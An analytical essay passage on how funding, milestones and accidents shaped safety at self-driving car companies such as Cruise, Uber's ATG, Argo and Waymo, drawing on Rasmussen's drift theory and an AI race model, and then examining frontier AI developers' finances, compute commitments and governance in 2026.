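Tesla may still face consequences for its approach. Federal regulators are investigating its Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. But ten years have passed since Musk's first promise, and executives who expect to be rewarded for a decade have little reason to fear what investors might do afterward. Tesla is the strongest counterexample to the idea that investors punish companies for overpromising. It is a less certain counterexample on safety, because its driverless cars have not been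 compared with human drivers the way Waymo's have.

### A parent that could wait

A company with patient funding can keep its safety drivers longer, buy better sensors and delay a launch that looks risky. It can also survive years of losses. Patient funding could therefore have made Waymo both safer and more successful even if no investor cared about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor do not address this possibility when they argue that the link between safety and success is causal.

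In 2009, Google began paying for the self-driving car project that became Waymo, more than a decade before there were enough driverless miles to compare with human driving. It kept paying after Sergey Brin's 2012 prediction proved too optimistic. Google cannot have provided that early money because of Waymo's crash record, which did not exist yet.

Alphabet could also bear the cost more easily than GM. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss at Other Bets equaled about 5% of Alphabet's operating income of $40.6 billion. Cruise's loss in 2023 equaled about a third of GM's net profit. Operating income and net profit differ, but far too little to explain the gap. GM therefore stood to gain much more than Alphabet from either launching early or quitting.

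Cruise and Waymo are still the best pair for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is good for business, because both had rich parent companies and worked in the same city under the same regulators. Cruise expanded faster, handled an accident badly and lost its permits, while Waymo kept operating. That supports the argument, although GM's weaker finances may have encouraged Cruise to hurry. Argo and Uber's ATG are evidence against it, because Argo closed though no accident forced it to, while ATG raised money at a higher valuation after a fatal accident.

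Safety most likely protected Waymo's business but didn't attract its funding. A fatal crash or a cover-up could have led to Waymo losing its permits, and perhaps the support of its parent, Alphabet. But Alphabet's money came first, and it allowed Waymo to be cautious. As Starsky discovered, a developer without such a parent could not count on caution to attract the same funding.

### The industry's finances in 2026

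Money was plentiful again for some self-driving car companies in 2026. Uber planned to spend $10 billion on robotaxis, and Travis Kalanick, its former chief executive, returned to the industry. The British company Wayve, whose backers include Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber, let employees sell shares at a valuation of $8.5 billion, according to *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation* (Prior, 2026). Wayve had far less experience of driverless operation than Waymo, so its investors must have been betting on its technology rather than a proven safety record.

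Volkswagen, by contrast, failed to find outside investors for Moia. Nothing suggests that investors turned Moia down over safety. It was a much smaller business than Waymo, and Volkswagen had already withdrawn from Argo. Investors in 2026 appear to have favored companies that might dominate a large market, much as they did in 2016, except that one company now had a large service to show them.

In October, Waymo took out its first loan, borrowing $5 billion after originally seeking a little over $3 billion, as Dina reported in *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (2026). The interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and that margin alone costs about $260 million a year. Lenders expect their interest on time, whereas shareholders can wait indefinitely for a return. At the time of the loan, NHTSA was investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

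Waymo planned to use the money to expand from about 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report carried by Eastmoney (2026). That would be a fivefold increase in little more than a year, from a company known for moving slowly. Waymo has much better evidence of safety than Cruise had when planning its own expansion, at least for the city streets where Waymo already operates. But it was also opening in new cities and countries, where that evidence is less reliable.

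Alphabet's patience with Waymo may have limits too. Its shares lost $482 billion in value on October 29, its worst day as a public company. Analysts blamed Google's search business, not Waymo, but Hong notes that shareholders were also punishing Alphabet for how much it spends. Its quarterly capital spending had more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion. Most of that went to data centers and other equipment for AI, which Waymo now has to compete with for Alphabet's money.

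## What did money, promised dates and accidents each do?

The histories of these companies suggest a causal chain. A company's funding depends on reaching a milestone, so its managers start measuring progress internally by that milestone. Safeguards that slow this progress begin to look like obstacles, and the company weakens them. An accident follows and causes a delay, so the company needs more capital to survive until it can launch.

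No company clearly went through the whole sequence. Uber's ATG is the best evidence that measures of progress can weaken safeguards, and Cruise is the best evidence about money. Argo and Starsky closed without a serious accident.

| Step in the chain | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding depends on a milestone | Cruise; ATG in part | Argo and Starsky reached milestones and closed; Tesla missed them and kept its investors | Strong for Cruise, mixed overall |
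| The milestone becomes an internal measure | ATG | Starsky | Fairly strong for ATG, thin elsewhere |
| The measure makes safeguards look like obstacles | ATG | Argo | Fairly strong for one decision |
| An accident follows | ATG; Cruise in part | Argo | Strong for ATG |
| The accident causes delay | ATG and Cruise | None of the five | Strong |
| Delay raises the capital needed | ATG, Argo and Cruise | None of the five | Near certain, but the amount is hard to measure |

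### Money that waited for a milestone

In May 2018, SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million due when the deal closed and $1.35 billion due when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment," as General Motors announced. The second payment would have covered about 22 months of Cruise's spending at the 2018 rate. Fortune (2018) reported that the deal was supposed to fund a ride service starting in 2019.

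This is the clearest case of funding that depended on a milestone, and the terms were set before anyone knew how Cruise would end. The milestone was readiness rather than a date, so the terms did not simply reward haste. SoftBank's Michael Ronen said that Cruise's approach to safety, as well as its speed, had helped clinch the deal. According to Fortune (2018), neither side could try to cash out for seven years, so SoftBank could not threaten to leave whenever a launch slipped.

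Fortune (2022) reported that Cruise met the condition in February 2022 by operating fully driverless cars. SoftBank never made the second payment. General Motors (GM) bought SoftBank's shares for $2.1 billion in March 2022 and invested the $1.35 billion itself, according to its annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*). The second payment had given Cruise an incentive to launch, but the company could survive without it because it had meanwhile raised money from other investors at rising valuations.

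Employees had a financial interest in progress too. Until March 2022, their share awards paid out only if they stayed long enough and Cruise met a "liquidity" condition, which usually means a sale of the company or a stock market listing. Cruise then dropped that condition, and GM began offering to buy employees' shares every quarter. It paid about $600 million for them in 2022 and $300 million in 2023. Employees therefore gained when Cruise's valuation rose, although no published evidence shows that this influenced a safety decision.

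Milestones and money were less closely linked at other companies. ATG's leaders feared that Uber's chief executive would cancel the project, but a year after its fatal crash the unit raised $1 billion without having launched anything. Starsky sent a truck with nobody in it down a public highway and Argo took the safety drivers out of some cars, yet neither could find new investors. Tesla missed its robotaxi dates for years and still raised billions. Managers may have believed that a milestone would secure their funding, and that belief could create pressure even when it was wrong.

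### From a launch date to a weaker safeguard

ATG had a deadline for starting a ride service and tracked its progress in miles driven and miles per intervention. Some employees told reporters that they earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. But the bonus program described in the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* graded people on professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership. The driver in the Tempe crash had received this bonus, and none of its criteria rewarded distance driven.

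Both accounts can be true if the milestone bonuses, which Uber said only a few people received, went to engineers or managers. Pressure to meet targets probably reached the people who decided how many cars to run, but there is little sign that it reached safety drivers through their pay.

The second safety driver is the best example of a safeguard that got in the way of a target. Removing that driver let ATG run more cars without waiting to hire more staff. But if Robbie Miller, the manager who warned executives before the crash, was right that ATG needed far fewer cars, the company gave up a safeguard for mileage that was of little use.

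The limit on automatic braking is a harder case because the engineers had a safety reason for it and may also have wanted a smoother ride. ATG capped braking at 0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity, but the NTSB notes that the car could have averaged 0.92 g on the road in Tempe. At 43 mph, braking that hard would have stopped the car in about 68 feet, and Herzberg was about 73 feet away when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but immediate full braking might have just avoided her or at least made the impact much slower.

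Cruise fits this step less well. Its car dragged the pedestrian during a maneuver that the company had added as a safety feature, meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition." Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the term means only a stable stop and the standard that defines it excludes safety from its scope. Cruise's mistake was to trust a safeguard that could not detect a person under the car. A company with no deadline could have made the same mistake, though it might have kept safety drivers in its cars for longer and so avoided the consequences.

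Argo is the clearest evidence that pressure does not always lead a company to drop safeguards. It missed its 2021 launch date and needed new investors, but still kept two trained people in each test car. This may be because of Argo's managers, or because Ford was willing to move the date.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

ATG's loss of one safeguard after another resembles a process that Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He thought of a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the organization, crossing another gives its staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

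Within this space, people constantly try small changes to how they work. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and people naturally look for ways to reduce their own effort. Both pressures move work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while the campaigns last. Rasmussen concluded that organizations under competitive pressure will very likely drift toward accidents, even if nobody decides to take a large risk.

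Having several safeguards can hide the drift. When one of them fails, the others usually prevent an accident, so nobody sees any effect and the failure becomes normal. Rasmussen's main example was a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers and scheduling had each tried to save time or money, and none could see how their decisions would combine. A small variation in someone's behavior was then enough to sink the ship. Rasmussen thought that without that mistake, another would eventually have caused an accident.

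Much of this fits ATG. It removed the second driver, switched off Volvo's braking system and rarely checked its recordings of drivers, and for months nothing seemed to go wrong. The NTSB found that ATG's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash listed only two incidents in which a test car in self-driving mode hit something. One car hit a bent post, and the other hit a parked car when its driver swerved away from oncoming traffic. ATG had a technical team for system safety, as the NTSB reported, but no manager whose main job was to notice how much now depended on one person's attention.

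Rasmussen also warned that people adapt to improvements in ways that use up the extra safety. ATG's new tablet made it easier to record events during a drive. The company used this improvement to run more cars with one person in each, when it could have kept two people in the car and given both more time to watch the road.

The theory has two weaknesses here. It describes organizations drifting away from an established way of working, but ATG had never had a formal safety plan. Some of its safeguards were missing from the start, which points to inexperience as much as to drift. The theory is also hard to disprove because it sets no time limit. Argo's record seems to contradict it, but a defender could reply that Argo closed before the drift became noticeable.

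Rasmussen preferred to make the safety boundary visible and teach people to work near it. He thought a wider margin alone would fail because people would gradually use it up. A self-driving company would have struggled to follow his advice, because miles per intervention was a poor measure of how close a car was to killing someone.

### A mathematical model of a race

Rasmussen's theory concerns pressure inside one organization. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a short mathematical model of the fear of a rival. They designed it for a race to build the first powerful AI, but wrote that it could apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

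In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* "enmity," but it can also represent how much a company expects to lose by coming second.

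Suppose two teams are racing, neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and *μ* and *e* are both 1. Losing is then as bad as a disaster. If both teams start with a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its level to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, for an average loss of about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

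Teams in this position choose a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the example, both teams choose complete safety. If three more teams join instead, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. A higher *μ* reduces the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the original example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if both teams have this knowledge. A team with a large lead can be careful without losing it, but when the teams are close, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

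The model helps explain why Uber and Ford behaved differently. Travis Kalanick thought Uber would become irrelevant if a rival developed the technology first, so for him *e* was close to 1. Ford's chief executive expected to be able to buy the technology later, which implies a much lower *e*. Waymo's caution also fits the model, since it was far ahead of its rivals by the available measures. But Waymo also had investors willing to wait, which the model leaves out.

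Kalanick seems to have overestimated how much Uber would lose by coming second. In the model, a team that overestimates this loss, *e*, takes risks it would otherwise avoid. When Uber gave ATG to Aurora, Uber received a 26% stake in Aurora and what Aurora's chief executive called a "preferred relationship," according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber, hard hit by pandemic, sells its robot vehicle division*. Uber survived without its own self-driving technology and could still offer other companies' robotaxis.

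In the model, safety always slows a team down, because *s* is subtracted directly from *c*. The second safety driver did slow ATG down if its goal was to run as many cars as possible, but less so if the goal was better software, as Miller's advice about the fleet implies. At Cruise, more safety might have sped up the company, since a car that stayed still after a collision would probably have spared it a long suspension. The model cannot represent this effect because each team chooses its safety level once and the race then ends. A disaster in the model also harms every team equally, whereas Cruise's accident removed one of Waymo's competitors.

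### How accidents turned into delay

ATG's crash and Cruise's collision both led to long delays, but the accidents alone did not determine how long the delays lasted. ATG had to build safety systems that it could have built earlier, and Cruise had to regain regulators' trust after withholding the worst of what had happened.

Delays also happened without accidents. Argo's launch, for example, slipped from 2021 to 2022 because the technology was not ready. A company's backers had to pay for the extra time whatever caused the delay.

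### What the delay cost Cruise

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and GM ended its funding of Cruise thirteen and a half months later, on December 10, 2024. Cruise lost about $3.48 billion in 2023, or $290 million a month. At that rate, it would have lost about $3.9 billion between the suspension and the end of funding.

That estimate is too high, because Cruise cut its costs after the suspension. In January 2024, GM said it would spend $1 billion less on Cruise that year (Michigan Public, 2024). GM's annual report has the figures for two better estimates, which use the 2023 rate for the last 2.2 months of 2023 and the 2024 rate for the next 11.3 months.

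| Basis of the estimate | Monthly rate in 2023 | Monthly rate in 2024 | Cost of 13.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline loss for 2023, applied throughout | $290 million | $290 million | $3.9 billion |
| Loss before interest, tax and special charges | $225 million | $142 million | $2.1 billion |
| Cash used in operations | $158 million | $183 million | $2.4 billion |

The two corrected rates moved in opposite directions. Cruise's loss before special charges fell by almost exactly the promised $1 billion, from $2.70 billion to $1.70 billion. But the cash it used rose from $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion, perhaps because it was paying bills from the year before. The cash figure may be too low, since GM had let Cruise postpone $1.3 billion in payments it owed GM by the end of 2024.

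The lower estimate also leaves out special charges. Cruise recorded about $500 million for restructuring in the last quarter of 2023, according to Silicon UK's *Cruise Faces $1bn Spending Cut By Parent GM*. In June 2024, it recorded another $600 million, mostly to write off assets for the Origin, its planned self-driving shuttle. Adding both charges raises the accounting cost to about $3.2 billion, though the write-off used little cash.

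The most useful figure for how much more money Cruise needed is $2.4 billion. Not all of it was wasted, because the engineers kept improving the software and Cruise would have spent heavily even with its permits. Lost fares made little difference, because Cruise's total revenue in 2023 was only $102 million, most of which GM classified as interest income.

Delay also makes future profits less valuable. GM says it aims to earn an average return of at least 20% on the capital it invests. At that rate, a profit that arrives 13.5 months late is worth nearly a fifth less today.

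GM could have afforded to continue. In November 2023, a few weeks after the suspension, its board approved a plan to buy back $10 billion of shares. That amount would have funded Cruise for more than four years at the rate Cruise used cash in 2024. In December 2024, GM's chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, said the company had talked to potential investors in Cruise but found no option that served GM's shareholders, S&P Global reported. Ford had also looked for outside investors before closing Argo.

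Cruise's shortage of money helps explain the timing of GM's decision to stop funding it. Cruise ended 2024 with $0.3 billion in available funds, which would have lasted less than two months at that year's rate of spending. GM therefore had to provide more money soon or stop. Uber had faced much the same choice in 2020, when ATG had used up most of its outside investment. In both cases, the accident had left the company with less progress to show its parent when money ran low.

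### How far five cases can go

Five companies are too few to show that accidents cause self-driving companies to fail. Four of the five closed, changed hands or lost their funding, including both that had a serious accident. If accidents had no effect on which companies failed, there would still be a 60% chance that both of those companies were among the four failures. Evidence that accidents mattered therefore has to come from what happened inside each company.

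The choice of cases also introduces bias, since most of them are well known because they failed. Dozens or even hundreds of other startups had entered the field by 2016. Some may have taken the same shortcuts as ATG without hurting anyone, and others may have been careful and closed with little notice. A fair test would include these companies and compare those under heavy pressure with those under little.

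The same bias affects the documents, because investigators went through ATG's and Cruise's records only after an accident. Outsiders know much less about how managers at Argo and Waymo set their targets. Careless decisions may look more common at ATG and Cruise partly because investigators looked for them there.

Motives are especially hard to establish afterward. Former employees who know about a crash may remember an ordinary deadline as reckless, and executives have reasons to deny that the deadline mattered. Evidence from before the outcome is more reliable. SoftBank's terms, Miller's email and ATG's 2017 messages about braking show that incentives and concerns existed, but none of them records a manager choosing to accept more danger to meet a date.

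Some events affected several companies at once. The pandemic cut Uber's revenue just before it gave up ATG, and one financial adviser quoted by Canadian Manufacturing praised the deal for removing "a big profit drag." Starsky closed in March 2020, although its funding round had failed before the pandemic began. Rising interest rates made investors harder to find in 2022, when Argo closed. Shocks like these can end companies at similar times whether or not they were careful. Cruise's end is harder to explain this way, because GM kept funding it through the pandemic and for more than two years after interest rates began to rise.

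## How dependent are frontier AI developers on investors and promised growth?

Frontier AI developers already have something to sell, which most self-driving companies never did. Cruise had revenue of $102 million in 2023, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But frontier AI developers have also agreed to buy far more computing capacity than their current revenue would cover, so they are counting on future growth.

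### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026

More is known about Anthropic than about OpenAI, because Anthropic had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public. It filed the first version, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, then added its third-quarter results on November 2 and a price range on November 10. OpenAI is still private, so the figures reported for it are harder to check.

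| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13 billion in 2025 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Burn rate | About $45 billion forecast for 2026 | None in the first half of 2026; operations brought in $3.9 billion |
| Cash held | Unclear | About $131 billion before its share sale |
| Compute commitments | About $750 billion to 2030 | $900.9 billion to 2045, about half of it before the end of 2030 |
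| Sources of capital | Private investors, in a smaller round than planned | Private investors, convertible notes, public shareholders and chip suppliers |
| Stock market listing | Moved to 2027 | Listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 |

OpenAI cannot keep spending at its current rate without outside funding. It reportedly spent $34 billion in 2025, more than two and a half times its revenue. If it burns $45 billion in 2026, that would be $3.75 billion a month, about 19 times what GM was spending on Cruise in late 2023. OpenAI has reduced the size of a funding round and moved its listing to 2027, so it will depend on private investors for longer. The smaller round does not prove that investors have lost faith, since a company may sell fewer shares because it dislikes the price.

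Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, roughly what GM spent on Cruise. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion and it spent $482 million on equipment and other capital items (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

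AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 as $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it would have to hand over, and it had to record the increase as a loss. No cash left the company through this adjustment, just as none left Ford when it wrote down its investment in Argo.

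Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $95 that afternoon. Anthropic thus had none of Argo's difficulty finding investors, although three weeks earlier Tully had reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

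### Why compute is harder to cut than a payroll

A company that runs short of money can lay off staff and, after severance, stop paying their wages. Uber let 300 test drivers go after the Tempe crash, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff within two months of losing its permits. A compute commitment, by contrast, is a contract to pay for computing capacity over future years, and the company owes the money whether or not revenue arrives.

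Suppose a developer has $12 billion in the bank and breaks even, with revenue of $3 billion a month and monthly costs of $1 billion for staff and $2 billion for compute. If its revenue falls by half, it loses $1.5 billion a month and runs out of money in eight months. If it could halve both costs, it would break even again. But if the compute contract is fixed and it can halve only the payroll, it still loses $1 billion a month and runs out of money in a year. Even if it dismissed all its staff, it would run out in two years.

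Much of Anthropic's spending is fixed. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google's contract is worth at least $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's nearly $45 billion, and that Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so if a data center is late, the payments for it are delayed too.

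Anthropic accepts these terms partly because flexible capacity is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

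The headline total overstates how firmly Anthropic is bound. When the total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion came from deals that Anthropic could terminate or that depended on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites SpaceX's prospectus for one large example. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centers, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost Anthropic less than $4 billion. But SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, can leave just as quickly.

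EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion for compute that it left out of the $895.4 billion total. Including this brings the total above $1 trillion.

Suppliers might give Anthropic more time if it could not pay, because many of them would lose money if it failed. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that chip suppliers planned to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale. Cape Fear Advisors describe a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Creditors in this position would probably rather renegotiate than see their customer go bankrupt. Ford and Volkswagen had less reason to keep Argo in business, since they could write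 off their investment and hire many of its engineers.

### How long would the money last?

Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so by the usual definition it had no burn rate and an unlimited runway. That could change quickly as its compute bills grow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion of the commitments falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The rest averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments for the first 12 months.

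Anthropic also has to pay its staff and cover other expenses. Tully puts its compute costs in the second quarter at $5.6 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 19% for that quarter, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges. This implies that costs other than compute were about $3.8 billion a quarter, or $15 billion a year. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. We can use these figures to estimate roughly what would happen if growth stopped.

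| | Revenue stays at the third-quarter rate | Revenue falls to half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $68 billion | $34 billion |
| Shortfall in the first year | $18 billion | $52 billion |
| Shortfall in each later year, to the end of 2030 | $64 billion | $98 billion |
| Runway without the share sale | About 3 years | About 2 years |
| Runway with the $81.3 billion from the share sale | More than 4 years | Nearly 3 years |

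The estimates assume that Anthropic cannot cancel anything, buys no further compute and keeps its other costs level. They also count all the money from the share sale as Anthropic's, although the prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell too. They leave out the chip suppliers' $26 billion. The true runway could be longer or shorter by a year or more.

Even so, Anthropic is much further from running out of money than Cruise was at the end of 2024, when Cruise had less than two months of cash left. To cover its costs from late 2027 on, Anthropic would need revenue of about $132 billion a year, nearly double its third-quarter rate. Its revenue grew 47% in that quarter, and two more quarters of the same growth would be enough to reach that level.

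Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its bills. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes in the 12 months from September. The company is trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. It told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

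Growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter. Nolan reports that cuts to some of Anthropic's prices, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while a rival model from OpenAI impressed them, though he expects growth to pick up again. If he is right about the cause, a developer with a disappointing model can lose business within months, a risk Uber's ATG did not face because it had no paying customers.

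Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in December 2025 that a developer has to order compute years before it knows what demand will be. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. That is cautious if the forecasts are sound, but nobody has much experience forecasting for a company whose revenue has grown thirteenfold in a year.

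OpenAI's position looks more precarious than Anthropic's, although its figures are too incomplete for a similar calculation. If OpenAI burned $45 billion a year, each $10 billion it held in cash would last about 81 days. Its commitments also fall due sooner, with about $750 billion promised by 2030, while Anthropic has promised about $452 billion by the end of that year and the rest over the following 15 years. Spread evenly over five years, OpenAI's commitments would be $150 billion a year, more than eleven times its 2025 revenue. Its revenue has presumably grown since then, but it would have to grow enormously for OpenAI to meet these commitments without new investors.

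These commitments can create deployment pressure even at a company with plenty of cash. Ford could delay Argo's launch from 2021 to 2022 and lose little except credibility, but a developer that postpones a model must still pay its suppliers on the original dates. It keeps earning money from its older models, however, so the delay does much less damage than the suspension that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

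### Revenue as OpenAI's guiding measure

In a memo, OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, which means revenue counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 20% a year, for example, $1 billion that arrives three months late counts as about $955 million.

Such a measure assigns a cost to every delay, including one for safety testing. In the example, three extra months of tests would cost $45 million for each $1 billion of expected revenue, and more if customers chose a rival's model in the meantime. A higher discount rate would raise the estimated cost further.

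Judging decisions by revenue can be compatible with safety. A manager who thinks a dangerous model would drive customers away should count the lost revenue, which could easily exceed the cost of a few months' delay. Revenue is a better guide than the test mileage that ATG pursued, because it can fall when customers reject a bad product, whereas total mileage can't fall. But the cost of a delay is much easier to estimate than the cost of an accident that may never happen, and harm to people who aren't customers may not reduce revenue at all.

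The pursuit of mileage very probably contributed to ATG's decision to remove the second safety driver. Brockman's memo is stronger evidence of a company-wide target than anything known about ATG, because Brockman is one of his company's leaders and set the measure in writing. But the memo does not show that the target has weakened a safeguard.

### What Anthropic told investors about automating research

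According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models do the research that produces better models, which is often called recursive self-improvement. He says the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

This belief resembles Travis Kalanick's fears for Uber. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams that hold such a belief take more risks. Anthropic may have better grounds for its belief than Kalanick had, because AI models that speed up a developer's research could help it extend its lead, while a self-driving car does not help its makers design the next one.

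Anthropic also warned investors that its models might improve so fast that it could not put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). On November 2, the company added that its internal estimates and expectations for future models suggested it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

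IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed that it had been slow to notice large increases in its research speed in the past, and that this could happen again. The company said that none of its current models had crossed the threshold and that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. It also said it was considering changing its framework to keep people in control.

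It is hard to judge a company's real intentions from its prospectus, because companies list every danger they can think of so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks. IT之家 adds that sceptics may see talk of self-improving AI as advertising. The November warning deserves more weight than most of the list, because it refers to internal estimates and because the admission about past speed-ups is unflattering. The admission implies that Anthropic's research may be advancing faster than the company can measure.

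### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

In June 2026, Anthropic called on AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will take most steps to pace frontier development only if the whole industry joins in. The exception is letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which he concludes it will do whatever its rivals do.

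A serious argument for this position is that if the most careful developer slows down alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. The argument is also convenient for a company that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it.

Anthropic could afford to slow down for a while. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate for a year, it would be about $18 billion short, or 8% of the roughly $228 billion it would have after the share sale. If customers left and revenue fell by half, the shortfall would be $52 billion, which it could still cover. In the short run, fear of rivals therefore explains Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone better than lack of money does. Over several years, its spending commitments would matter more, because the bills keep rising even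 if revenue doesn't.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. If so, Anthropic may be more cautious in practice than it told them. But shareholders who relied on the prospectus when they bought will have less reason to expect a costly pause, and may react badly to one.

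### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders will have trouble forcing decisions on Anthropic's managers. Its seven founders share control of a special class of stock that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people affected by its work.

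The trust has the right to elect most directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule it. It would gain real control only after enough founders had left, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

This arrangement removes a source of pressure that was decisive for Cruise and Argo. Nobody outside Anthropic can shut it down with a single decision, as GM did with Cruise and Ford did with Argo, or replace its managers for delaying a model. Shareholders can still sell, and managers have reason to care about the share price, partly because employees also hold shares.

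Founder control makes a company cautious only if the founders are cautious. At Uber, one of the founders, Kalanick, pushed the company to hurry. Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to delay a release if they want to, but outside shareholders who disagree will not be able to stop them from rushing if they are convinced that they must win a race.

### Google DeepMind's rich parent

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so it does not have to sell shares or find its own investors. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income was more than twice Anthropic's revenue, and Alphabet's capital spending was nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's commitments for the following year.

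Alphabet is also less likely to withdraw from AI than GM was to withdraw from robotaxis. GM could drop robotaxis and go on selling cars, whereas Alphabet builds AI into Google Search and its other main products.

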